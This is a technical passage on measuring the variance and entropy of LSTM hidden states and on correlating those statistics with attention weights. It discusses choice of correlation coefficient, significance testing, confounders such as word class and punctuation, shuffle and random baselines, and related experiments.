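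Normalizing the absolute values avoids that problem and gives shares of 0.44, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.39, with an entropy of 1.13. This entropy is low when a few units account for most of the state's magnitude. It ignores signs, is undefined when every value is zero, and is unreliable when every value is close to zero.

The entropy of a histogram measures how varied the values are, but it depends on the bins. With four equal bins between −1 and 1, each of the example's values falls in its own bin and the entropy is 1.39. With two bins, it is 0.69. When a state has only a few dozen units, most narrow bins are empty, so the entropy partly reflects the number of units.

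The Gaussian entropy formula treats the units as draws from a bell curve. Its result depends only on the variance, so it adds no information, and it is negative when the variance is below about 0.06. A version for many states uses their covariance matrix, but it requires more states than units. Otherwise the matrix has a determinant of zero and the formula gives minus infinity.

Clustering gives an entropy for a whole collection of states, which is high when the states are spread about evenly over many clusters. For a single word, the nearest equivalent is −ln p_k, which is large when the word's state belongs to a rare cluster. Both numbers depend on the clustering algorithm and its settings.

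Halving the example state shows how much the choice of conversion matters:

| Statistic | h | h/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across units | 0.295 | 0.074 |
| Norm | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Softmax entropy | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| Absolute-value entropy | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Histogram entropy, four fixed bins | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian entropy | 0.81 | 0.12 |

When a hidden state is scaled down, its softmax entropy rises, its Gaussian entropy and its histogram entropy with fixed bins fall, and its absolute-value entropy stays the same. Histogram entropy also stays the same if the bins stretch to fit each state. A claim that important words have "high-entropy" states is therefore meaningless without the formula used to compute the entropy.

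None of the single-state measures in the table depends on which unit holds which value, either. Reversing the units gives (−0.7, 0.1, −0.2, 0.8), which has the same variance, norm and entropies. But the cosine between the two states is −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. A dot-product attention layer could give one a high score and the other a low one, and a linear probe could assign them different tags.

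Attention entropy is a separate quantity, computed from the attention weights over a text. These weights already sum to 1, so they need no conversion, and each text has one entropy value. The five weights in the Janet example have an entropy of 1.33 nats, out of a maximum of 1.61. A language model's prediction is also a probability distribution, and its entropy measures uncertainty about the next word. Applying a softmax to the units of h adds a step that isn't part of the network, and the resulting entropy doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about anything.

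### Why softmax entropy nearly repeats the variance

When the values in a state are small, its softmax entropy is almost entirely determined by its variance. Write δ_i for the difference between unit i and the average unit. Subtracting the average doesn't affect a softmax, so the entropy is

```
H = ln Σ_i exp(δ_i) − Σ_i p_i δ_i
```

For small δ, exp(δ) is about 1 + δ + δ²/2. The δ_i sum to zero and their squares sum to d·v, where v is the variance, so the two terms become

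```
ln Σ_i exp(δ_i) ≈ ln[d (1 + v/2)] ≈ ln d + v/2
Σ_i p_i δ_i     ≈ (1/d) Σ_i (1 + δ_i) δ_i = v
H               ≈ ln d − v/2
```

For the four-unit state, this gives 1.386 − 0.148 = 1.239, which matches the exact value to three decimals. For the halved state, the approximate and exact values are both 1.349. The approximation is unusually good for the full-size state because the next two corrections nearly cancel. It is worse when a state has a long tail of values on one side.

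An LSTM's hidden state suits the approximation because its units lie between −1 and 1. The largest softmax share is therefore at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest, and the entropy is at most about 0.47 nats below ln d. For 512 units, every possible state has a softmax entropy between 5.76 and 6.24 nats, so a chart of the entropy with an axis starting at zero would look almost flat.

If the variance of h_t correlates with attention at 0.3, the state's softmax entropy will probably correlate at close to −0.3, which should not count as a separate finding. The norm will usually give a similar result to the variance. It makes more sense to report one of these measures of size together with the absolute-value entropy, which depends on the state's shape but not its size.

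### Saturated units, large values and scale

Many units in a trained LSTM have values near a few fixed numbers. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) trained a one-layer language model on newspaper text and plotted the values of its internal vectors. The forget gate was mostly near 0 or 1, and the amount added to the cell state, i_t ⊙ g_t in the earlier equations, was mostly near −1, 0 or 1. Since the cell adds up these amounts, its values clustered around whole numbers, and the hidden state's values clustered near 0, ±0.75 and ±1. The cluster near 0.75 is expected when the cell value is 1 and the output gate is open, since tanh(1) is about 0.76.

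If most units in a hidden state are near 0 and the rest are split evenly between values near 1 and −1, the variance across units is close to the fraction of units in the second group. For example, if a tenth of the units are near 1 or −1, the variance is about 0.1. The variance therefore mostly measures how many units the output gate lets through. A histogram should have a bin centred on zero, because a bin edge there would split the large group of near-zero units by sign, even though their values barely differ.

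The cell state has no upper limit, so a few of its units can dominate a statistic. When Shibata and colleagues added brackets to the text to mark its grammatical structure, one cell unit tracked nesting depth with a correlation of 0.998. Such a unit takes larger values in deeply nested sentences, which alone could raise the variance of the cell state.

Suppose that 511 of 512 cell values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the last one is 10. That one value raises the variance from 0.09 to about 0.28 and cuts the softmax entropy from about 6.2 nats to 0.26, so the approximation above no longer works. Recomputing the statistic without the few largest units shows whether they produced the result.

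Rescaling each unit to the same mean and variance over a corpus also prevents some units from dominating, but the variance of a rescaled state then measures how unusual the state is for that network, so a unit that is always near 0.9 stops contributing.

The layer also matters. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that as Transformers get deeper, the states move away from the origin, and differences between contexts make up a growing share of the total variance compared with differences between words. In a network with several LSTM layers, the statistic should come from the layer that feeds the attention layer. For a BiLSTM, it helps to compute the statistic separately for each half. Each half starts from a state of zeros, so the left-to-right half may have small values at the beginning of a text and the right-to-left half at the end.

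### Memory for different word classes

Words differ in how strongly they affect an LSTM's state. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured this in a language model with 256 LSTM units trained on the Penn Treebank. They calculated how much each coordinate of the cell state would change after a tiny change in each coordinate of a word's embedding, either at that word or τ words later. Averaging over positions gives a matrix, which they split into separate directions:

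```
G_τ = average of ∂c_t / ∂x_{t−τ} = s₁ a₁ b₁ᵀ + s₂ a₂ b₂ᵀ + ...
```

Each b is a direction in the embedding space, each a is the matching direction in the cell state, and the singular value s is the strength of the connection between them. The largest, s₁, corresponds to the property of the word that the network retains best. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labels to find this property.

With τ = 0, the values of s₁ by word class were:

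| Word class | Embeddings trained with the network | Pretrained embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 |

Pronouns come first in both columns, but nouns drop from second place to last place. In the follow-up, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq point out a problem with scale. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and the network's input weights by the matrix's inverse changes the gradients but not the states or predictions. They therefore rescaled the embeddings to vary equally in every direction. Before this correction, s₁ was 2.66 for the network with jointly trained embeddings and 0.55 for the one with pretrained embeddings. Afterwards, the network with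 pretrained embeddings had the larger value.

With the correction, nouns and verbs had the strongest effect on the cell state, followed by adjectives. Determiners, conjunctions and prepositions had the weakest effect, and pronouns no longer ranked first. The follow-up also fixed a preprocessing error and trained on longer sequences, so the correction may not explain the whole change. The low ranking of conjunctions and prepositions is the more dependable result, at least when the embeddings are trained with the network.

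The follow-up tested the method on an artificial sequence in which the network had to recall a symbol after 15 repetitions of another. The symbol's influence on the cell state fell at first, then grew as the time to predict it approached, and was small once the task no longer required it. In ordinary text, the influence of "the" fell to about a third after 1.5 words, while the influence of "congressional" took about nine words to fall that far.

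Rare words had a much larger s₁ than frequent words. It was at least 3 for 99 percent of words that occurred fewer than 10 times in training, and below 1 for 75 percent of those that occurred 500 times or more. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that rare words carry more meaning and so should get more memory. But part of the difference could come from the averaging, because gradients from different contexts partly cancel and a rare word has few contexts to average. Computing s₁ for each occurrence before averaging would test this.

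Shibata and colleagues found word classes most clearly in the amount added to the cell state at each word. They averaged this vector for each word, because frequent words otherwise dominated the variance, and looked for the main directions of variation. The first direction separated nouns from verbs, even though they used no labels. The words most similar to "her" by this vector were "his", "my", "the" and "its", while the cell state itself gave "his", "mother", "playing" and "mind", which mixes grammar with topic. The update to the cell state may therefore be a better starting point than the hidden state for a statistic related to part of speech.

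### Entropy within clusters

Entropy can also measure how well clusters of states match known categories. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained recurrent networks on 59 regular languages. These are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. The correct machine state is known after every symbol, so each of the network's vectors has a true label q. The ambiguity of a cluster k is the entropy of its labels:

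```
ambiguity(k) = −Σ_q p(q | k) log_Q p(q | k)      Q = number of machine states
```

A cluster with a single label scores 0, and one with equal shares of every label scores 1. For a machine with two states, a cluster split 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

Among 1,350 networks with at least 80 percent accuracy, a linear classifier trained on the labels separated the machine states perfectly in 91 percent of cases. K-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres without using labels, did so in 58 percent of cases when it had eight times as many clusters as the machine had states. Its ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for the LSTM.

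Low ambiguity is easy to achieve with enough clusters, since a cluster with one member always scores 0. At its finest setting, the mean shift algorithm scored perfectly on 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes found about 1,500 clusters among 2,500 vectors. Any report of the entropy therefore has to include the number of clusters.

Natural text has a similar problem. When clusters mostly reflect one or two words or punctuation, as those of Hiebert and colleagues do, the entropy of their part-of-speech tags would be low even if the states encoded only word identity. A fair baseline would be the same entropy computed with the states grouped by word.

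### What activation sizes reveal about a text

The distribution of activation values can identify some kinds of text, even without a record of which unit held which value. An informal experiment tested six Transformer models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences that covered ten topics and had attributes such as being in Japanese or in capitals. For each category, the experimenter estimated the distribution of activation values in each layer, then assigned new sentences to the category that fitted best. This worked very well for Japanese and moderately well for Spanish and for text in capitals, but many F1 scores for topics were between 0.2 and 0.35.

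Using only the extreme values improved the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four of the models, but it failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models. The extreme values in an LSTM's hidden state may be less informative because the state's values are bounded. If its activation sizes also vary with language or capitalization, a corpus that mixes languages or capitalization styles will produce differences in variance unrelated to which words matter.

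## Correlating a hidden-state statistic with attention weights

Once every word has a variance or an entropy, checking whether that statistic correlates with the attention weights takes a few lines of code. Most of the work is finding out what else could have produced the correlation. The steps below are for a classifier that takes one text as input.

### One correlation per text

1. Run held-out texts through the frozen network, with dropout off. Save the hidden states that enter the attention layer and the weights that come out.
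2. Remove padding, the dummy tokens that software adds to make the texts in a batch equally long.
3. Compute the chosen statistic for each remaining word.
4. Correlate the statistics with the weights within each text, which gives one coefficient per text.
5. Report the mean and standard deviation of the coefficients and the share that are statistically significant, preferably with a histogram.

Jain and Wallace follow much the same steps to compare attention weights with measures of word importance. They report most results separately for each class, which is worth copying. In hospital records, a few words may indicate that a patient has diabetes, while no particular words indicate its absence, so attention may behave differently in the two classes.

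In a translation model, the attention weights change with every output word but the hidden states of the source sentence don't. A statistic of those states therefore can't explain the changes, so it makes sense to compare it with the average weight each source word receives across the output words.

Conicity and attention entropy each have one value per text, so they have to be correlated across texts, which makes text length a confounder. Conicity tends to fall as texts get longer, as the previous section explained, while the entropy of evenly spread attention rises, from 2.30 nats for ten words to 4.61 for a hundred. In a corpus of texts of different lengths, the two would therefore correlate negatively even if they were otherwise unrelated. Comparing texts of similar length avoids this.

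### Why pooling all the words misleads

It is tempting to skip step 4, put the words of all the texts into one long list and compute a single correlation. But the attention weights in a text sum to 1, so the average weight is 0.1 in a ten-word text and 0.001 in a thousand-word text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that every single weight has to shrink in this way if the scores stay within a fixed range. For a text of T words,

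```
exp(−δ) / T  ≤  α_j  ≤  exp(δ) / T        δ = highest score − lowest score
```

An LSTM classifier with one fixed query meets the condition. Its hidden units lie between −1 and 1, so a dot-product score can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the query's entries, and the tanh limits an additive score in the same way. If δ is 2, weights in a ten-word text lie between 0.014 and 0.74, and weights in a thousand-word text are at most 0.0074, so the least attended word in the short text has a larger weight than the most attended word in the long one.

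Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its attention on the right item at those sizes, but the weights spread out as the sets grew. Softmax weights can stay concentrated only if the gap between scores widens, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length. The paper also describes α-entmax, an alternative to the softmax that can set weights to exactly zero and keep the rest large in texts of any length.

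Suppose the hidden states in a corpus have a variance of about 0.3 in short texts and 0.1 in long ones. In the pooled list, variance will correlate positively with attention weight, even if the two are unrelated within every text. Averaging over each text first doesn't help. The average weight in a text of length T is always 1/T, so the result would only show how the statistic varies with length.

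Logarithms remove the problem:

```
log α_j = e_j − log Σ_k exp(e_k)
```

The last term is the same for every word in a text, so within a text the log weight is the score e_j minus a constant. The ratio of two weights therefore depends only on the difference between their scores. As *Sessa* (2026) notes, if the scores in a text differ by at most δ, no weight is more than exp(δ) times another, however many words the text has. Log weights keep these ratios as differences, and we can compare them across texts after subtracting each text's average.

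When texts are short, a separate correlation coefficient for each one is very noisy. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a method for studies that measure each person several times, and it works equally well with texts in place of people. It fits a line to each text, with the same slope for all texts but a separate intercept for each. This is equivalent to subtracting each text's averages from both variables and then computing one Pearson correlation across all texts. In their made-up example of ten people with five measurements each, the correlation is 0.96 within people but 0.13 between the people's averages.

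The method fits one common slope to all the texts, and its coefficient measures how well that slope fits them. Log attention weights are a better input than raw weights, because a given difference in score produces a much smaller difference in raw weight in a long text than in a short one. The common slope can be near zero if the slope really differs between texts, for instance if high variance raises attention in positive reviews and lowers it in negative ones. Bakdash and Marusich therefore recommend plotting the data. When there is enough data, they also recommend multilevel models, which let the slope vary between texts.

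### Pearson, Kendall and weighted Kendall

Write s_j for the statistic of word j, with bars for averages over the text:

```
Pearson       r = Σ (s_j − s̄)(α_j − ᾱ) / √[Σ (s_j − s̄)² · Σ (α_j − ᾱ)²]
Kendall       τ = (C − D) / (C + D)
weighted τ    the same, but each pair of words counts 1/rank_i + 1/rank_j
```

Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the statistic and the weights. Kendall's coefficient compares every pair of words, using only how the two words rank on the statistic and on the weight. C is the number of pairs in which the word with the higher statistic also has the higher weight, and D is the number in which it has the lower weight. These formulas assume there are no ties. Software usually offers a version of Kendall's coefficient called tau-b that adjusts for ties. This version is necessary for α-entmax because many of its weights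 are exactly zero and therefore tied.

The three can disagree badly about the same text:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the state | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Pearson's r is 0.99, because word 1 is far above the others on both measures. Kendall's τ is −0.20, because the two measures agree on the order of the four pairs that include word 1 but disagree on the other six, although the attention weights within each of those six pairs differ by at most 0.03. The weighted version of τ is 0.16.

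Pearson's r depends almost entirely on word 1 here. If that word's variance were 0.05 instead of 0.40, r would be −0.94. Such dependence is common because attention often concentrates on a few words. Using log weights reduces the influence of word 1 only slightly in this example, giving an r of 0.92.

Kendall's coefficient has the opposite weakness. In a 200-word review, most pairs consist of two words that the network barely uses, and their order may be close to random. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* uses Pearson's coefficient for this reason. It reports a correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients in a classifier for hockey and baseball posts, whereas Jain and Wallace found Kendall coefficients of about 0.1 on the same task. The two studies trained different networks, so the choice of coefficient can't explain the whole difference. The two coefficients also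 have different scales. For data that follow a bell curve, Kendall's τ is (2/π) arcsin r, where r is Pearson's coefficient, so an r of 0.72 corresponds to a τ of only 0.51.

Jain and Wallace accept that noise from irrelevant words may lower their correlation coefficients. They reply that the same noise should also lower the correlation between two measures of importance, yet that correlation is much higher. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain their whole result, but an ordinary τ is still just as hard to interpret.

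*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) developed the weighted version above for a similar problem with web pages. Ranking English Wikipedia pages by the number of links to them gives nearly the same top pages as PageRank, which also considers where the links come from. But τ between the two rankings was 0.75, because most of the four million pages have few links and their order is noisy. Among pages with one or two links, τ was 0.31. The weighted coefficient for all pages was 0.95.

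The coefficient depends partly on the choice of weights. With weights that fall off as the square of the rank, Vigna's coefficient rose to 1.00 and no longer distinguished between several different rankings. With logarithmic weights, it was 0.76, hardly different from the ordinary τ. Vigna adds the weights of the two items in a pair because multiplying them would make a swap between the first and last items count for almost nothing. Since neither ranking is the true one, the calculation uses the ranks from each in turn and averages the two results.

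*Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several other schemes, including one that replaces rank i with wⁱ, for some w below 1, and computes a Pearson correlation on the results. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, use the attention weights themselves to weight the pairs. Trying several coefficients and reporting the highest will usually produce some correlation, so it is best to choose one in advance. To test whether the most attended words have unusual states, I would use Vigna's coefficient and report the ordinary τ next to it for comparison with older work.

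### Significance in long texts

If the statistic and the weights were unrelated, τ would still differ from zero by chance. SciPy's *Kendall’s tau test* gives its variance for n words without ties:

```
variance of τ = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))
```

A coefficient is significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The lengths below are averages from three of Jain and Wallace's datasets:

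| Kind of text | Words | Smallest significant τ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from a film review | 19 | 0.33 |
| Whole film review | 179 | 0.10 |
| Hospital record | 2,188 | 0.03 |

A τ of 0.03 means that 51.5 percent of pairs are in the same order and 48.5 percent are not. That is statistically significant in a text as long as a hospital record, while a τ of 0.3 in a single sentence isn't. Jain and Wallace's coefficients for negative film reviews averaged 0.40 for sentences and 0.37 for whole reviews, but were significant in 59 percent of the sentences and all of the reviews. The share of significant texts therefore reflects text length more than attention, so the average coefficient is the better measure.

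The bell-curve approximation is poor for texts of ten words or fewer, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* refers readers to special tables. The weighted coefficient needs a different variance for texts of any length.

The formula also assumes that the words are independent observations, but each hidden state carries over much of the previous one. If a stretch of ten words has both high variance and high attention, that may be one coincidence rather than ten. The true threshold is therefore higher than the one in the table, possibly by a lot. Different texts are closer to independent, so a confidence interval for the average should treat each text as one observation.

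### The dependence built into attention

In a single-text classifier, a word's hidden-state variance and its attention score are both computed from the same hidden state, h_j, so a correlation between them is less surprising than it would be if they had separate origins. With a dot-product score, a linear regression on all the units of h_j would predict the score perfectly. The open question is how much of the score a single statistic of h_j predicts.

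Suppose a text has two words, one with the four-unit state from the previous section, h = (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7), and the other with the state h/2. Their variances are 0.295 and 0.074. If the scoring weights are (1, 0, 0, −1), the scores are 1.5 and 0.75 and the attention weights are 0.68 and 0.32, so the word with the higher variance gets more attention. If the scoring weights are (−1, 0, 0, 1), both scores change sign and the attention weights swap, so the word with the lower variance gets more attention.

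When the states of a text point in roughly the same direction, their lengths will correlate strongly with the scores, and variance usually increases with length. The sign of the correlation depends on whether that shared direction agrees with the scoring weights. A strong correlation can therefore come from the geometry of the states alone.

The dependence has a limit, however. Swap the first and last units of h to get h' = (−0.7, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), and let these be the states of a two-word text:

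| | Variance | Norm | Softmax entropy | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.295 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| h' | 0.295 | 1.09 | 1.24 | −1.5 | 0.05 |

The two words have identical statistics, but one gets nearly twenty times the attention of the other because only the scores depend on the order of the units.

The norm limits the score, which must lie between −‖h‖‖w‖ and ‖h‖‖w‖, where w is the vector of scoring weights. Here the limits are about −1.54 and 1.54, and the scores of h and h' come close to both. A scatter plot of score against norm may therefore form a fan, with scores near zero for small norms and far above or below zero for large ones. Pearson's r can be zero for such a plot even though the score and norm are related. Correlating the norm with the absolute value of the score would detect this relationship.

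This built-in dependence is weaker in some models. In a translation model, the decoder's query also affects the score. In the location-based version that Luong and colleagues tried, the encoder's states don't enter the score, so a correlation there would need another explanation.

### A common cause

Variance and attention may also correlate because both depend on some third property of the word. Suppose an eight-word text consists of four nouns and four function words, such as determiners and prepositions:

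| Nouns: variance | Nouns: attention | Function words: variance | Function words: attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Pearson's r is about 0.92 over all eight words, but zero among the nouns alone and among the function words alone. Nouns with a variance of 0.34 have the same attention weights as those with 0.30. The whole correlation comes from nouns having both higher variance and more attention than function words. Using Kendall's tau-b does not avoid this problem, since it is 0.67 for the eight words.

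The example becomes more extreme if we keep only the first and last rows and double the weights so that they sum to 1 again. The overall correlation is then 0.85, but it is −1 among the nouns and −1 among the function words, because in each class the word with the higher variance gets less attention.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis et al., 2013) argues that it is more common than people think, and most likely when someone draws a conclusion about subgroups from the whole population. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* defines the paradox more broadly, as any case where an association within subgroups differs from the one in the combined data. That definition would include the eight-word example.

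The example is invented, but a trained network could easily produce something similar. The probes showed that part of speech is readily available in hidden states, so an attention layer can respond to it. In the language models that Verwimp and colleagues analysed, nouns and verbs also affected the cell state more than determiners and prepositions.

### Adjusting for the kind of word

The direct remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each part of speech. A twenty-word sentence may contain only four nouns, too few for a separate correlation. One can instead take each word's variance and log weight, subtract the averages for words of the same class in the same text, and then pool the resulting values across texts. In the eight-word example, this reduces the correlation from 0.92 to zero, whether one uses the weights or their logarithms.

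Besides part of speech, word frequency and position could also be common causes. Rare words had a much stronger influence on the cell state in Verwimp and colleagues' models, and they are often the informative words in a classification task. An LSTM's states may also be unusually small near the start of a text and, in the right-to-left half of a BiLSTM, near the end. In *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning*, Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues (2019) trained a network with BiLSTMs and attention to tell whether two Amazon reviews have the same author, and noticed that it often highlighted the last sentence of a review.

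Punctuation deserves separate treatment because it can take a large share of the attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* reports these figures for ordinary LSTMs:

| Dataset | Share of tokens that are punctuation (%) | Share of attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 11.0 | 28.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Pairs of Quora questions | 11.6 | 23.0 |

The average punctuation mark in a Yelp review gets about three times as much attention as the average word. If the states at full stops also have unusual variance, perhaps because the network has just finished a sentence, these few tokens could produce most of the correlation. The correlation should therefore be computed both with and without punctuation. The network must still read the punctuation in both cases. The remaining weights don't need rescaling, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't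 change a correlation within a text.

Attention to punctuation can be justified. Boenninghoff and colleagues' network often highlighted hyphens, brackets and commas, which are useful clues to who wrote a text. Recomputing the correlation without punctuation shows how much of it punctuation accounts for, but not whether the attention to punctuation is justified.

A regression can handle all of these properties together:

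```
log α_j = text + class + position + b · s_j + c · log(frequency_j) + error
```

"Text", "class" and "position" are separate constants for each text, each part of speech and each band of positions, such as the first five words. The coefficient b shows whether the statistic still predicts attention among words that are alike in the other respects. Frequency and part of speech overlap a lot because nearly all function words are common, so it helps to add the terms one at a time and see which ones reduce b.

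A correlation that disappears after this adjustment is still real. In the eight-word example, high-variance words do get more attention, so variance alone could be used to predict the weights. Once the word's class is known, however, variance does not improve the prediction. Both the raw and adjusted correlations are worth reporting because they measure different things.

### Shuffling the weights

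Randomly shuffling the attention weights among the words within each text and recomputing the coefficient, perhaps a thousand times, shows what values arise by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a coefficient at least as high as the real one. This method works for any coefficient, including the weighted τ.

Shuffling the attention weights across all words tests whether the correlation could arise by chance. Shuffling them only within each word class also tests whether word class alone could explain it. In the eight-word example, only 1 in 70 unrestricted shuffles leaves the four largest weights on the nouns, and no other arrangement can reach a correlation of 0.92, so the real correlation looks highly significant. But when the weights are shuffled separately among nouns and among function words, the average correlation is also 0.92, so the real one is ordinary.

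Neither keeps neighbouring words together, so both make long texts look more informative than they are. An alternative is to shift the whole sequence of weights by a random number of words, moving the weights that fall off the end to the beginning. This gives each word the wrong weight but keeps runs of high weights together.

Jain and Wallace also shuffle attention weights, but they do so to test whether a classifier's output depends on them. They feed the shuffled weights back into the classifier 100 times per text and measure how much its output changes. The shuffles here do not affect the network's output.

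### Untrained networks and several seeds

A shuffle destroys every link between hidden states and attention weights, including the built-in one, so it can't show how much of the correlation is due to geometry. To estimate that, one can keep the trained encoder and replace the attention layer's scoring parameters with random numbers. This requires no training, so it is easy to repeat hundreds of times.

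The average over these random layers is uninformative for a dot-product score, because reversing the sign of the scoring weights reverses the order of the attention weights, so positive and negative values of τ cancel out. The spread of τ shows whether a trained layer's correlation is unusual. If the states all point in similar directions, many random layers will produce correlations near 1 or −1, and a correlation of 0.6 in a trained layer is not unusual. If random layers rarely produce correlations beyond ±0.2, a value of 0.6 needs an explanation that involves training.

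A fully untrained network, in which the encoder is random too, shows how much correlation the architecture and the text produce without training, through effects such as small hidden states at the beginning of a sequence. Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs did surprisingly well at part-of-speech tagging, so there is no reason to assume that this correlation will be zero.

Researchers should also train the network several times with different random seeds, because the scoring weights can end up favouring large states in one run and small states in another, even with the same design and data. Testing one network on thousands of texts gives a precise estimate for that network, but doesn't show how much the coefficient varies between networks. Wen and colleagues ran each combination of encoder and attention ten times, which is a reasonable number. The results should include the coefficient for every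 network, or at least the range.

It also helps to check whether the attention weights are stable across training runs. Boenninghoff and colleagues computed Kendall's τ between the weights from one run and those from the other runs of a five-fold cross-validation. They found high agreement, significant at the 1 percent level in every case. That significance is weak evidence of close agreement, because their reviews had at least 80 tokens, and at that length a τ of only 0.20 is significant. They also multiplied each word's weight by a weight for its sentence, so two runs that agreed only on which sentences matter would still show some agreement about words. If the weights change a lot between runs, a correlation between variance and the weights from one run reflects that run rather than the text.

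### Attention during training or afterwards

In most classifiers, the encoder and the attention layer train together, so either can adapt to the other. The attention layer may learn to favour states that already have high variance. Or the encoder may learn to give attended words more distinctive states, because the training signal for a hidden state depends on its weight:

```
signal to h_j = α_j · (signal to the context vector) + (signal through the scores)
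```

The first term is a hundred times as large for a word with a weight of 0.5 as for one with 0.005, though in an LSTM the difference is smaller because h_j also receives signals through its neighbours. Training could therefore enlarge the states of attended words and create a correlation that didn't exist before training.

One can separate the two explanations by training an encoder without attention, for instance as a language model or as a classifier that averages its hidden states, then freezing it and training an attention layer and an output layer on top. Because the frozen states cannot adapt to the attention layer, any correlation must come from how that layer responds to them. Wen and colleagues trained new attention layers on frozen states, but their encoders had apparently been trained with attention before.

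If the correlation is as strong when the attention layer is added to an already trained encoder as when the two are trained together, it doesn't depend on training the encoder with attention. If it appears only with joint training, the encoder probably adapted to the attention weights. The comparison is fair only if both networks classify about equally well and their encoders were trained on the same task, since a language model's states differ from a film-review classifier's for many reasons besides attention.

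## What experiments found about hidden states and attention

Literature searches found no published study that correlates the variance or entropy of individual hidden states with attention weights in a recurrent language network. One may exist that uses different terms, but for now there is no known value to compare a new result with. The nearest experiments measure other properties of the states, such as how much information they carry about the network's output or how similar they are to one another. Others measure how widely the attention is spread.

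One result does link attention to variance, but it concerns a graph of shopping queries and a network without recurrence. Dippel, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Attention improves concentration when learning node embeddings*, trained a feedforward network to predict which Amazon searches lead to the same products. The network splits each query into three-letter chunks, gives each chunk a vector and takes an attention-weighted average of the vectors. Averaged over many queries, the attention weight at position i was close to

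```
w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_k (1/σ_k²)        σ_i² = variance of the attention weights at position i
```

Statisticians use this formula to combine measurements of unequal reliability. For example, two measurements with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for a plain average. Dippel and colleagues conclude that attention helps by giving more weight to the more reliable parts of a query, which tend to come first.

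The variance here measures how much the attention weight at a position changes from query to query, not how much the units of a hidden state vary, so this is not evidence that words with low-variance hidden states get more attention. The evidence is also a plot of averages by position. Attention tends to fall along the query while its variance rises, and two quantities that both change steadily with position will correlate strongly even if nothing else connects them.

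### How informative the attended states are

Wen and colleagues asked whether attention goes to the hidden states that are most informative about the network's output. They measured how informative a hidden state is by the mutual information between its cluster and the output.

If a classifier calls half of all reviews positive, the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. A cluster label that lets someone guess the classifier's answer 90 percent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that allows 60 percent carries only 0.03. Mutual information describes a collection of states and has no value for a single word, so the researchers grouped the states by attention rank:

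1. Rank the hidden states in each test text by attention weight.
2. Put the top-ranked state of every text in one group, the second-ranked state of every text in another, and so on.
3. Replace each state with the number of its cluster, using k-means with 50 to 200 clusters. For classifiers with two classes, sort the outputs into five clusters as well.
4. Calculate the mutual information between cluster and output for each group.
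5. Correlate these values with the average attention weight at each rank, using a weighted Kendall coefficient.

The coefficient is 1 if mutual information falls steadily from the most attended rank to the least. Wen and colleagues calculated it for 99 models, one for each combination of three encoders, three kinds of attention and 11 datasets. The encoders were a BiLSTM, a convolutional network that reads a fixed window of words, and a simple network that processes each word separately.

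Averaged over encoders and datasets, the coefficient was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for "deep" attention (which computes the score with several layers), and 0.45 for dot-product attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention had the highest coefficient, 0.92. The coefficients were lower when the input was a pair of texts, as in question answering.

Attention weights tended to be more even in models with low coefficients. When Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a version that usually makes the weights more unequal, the coefficient rose or stayed the same in 85 of the 99 models. They therefore warn against drawing conclusions from how words rank when their weights are nearly equal.

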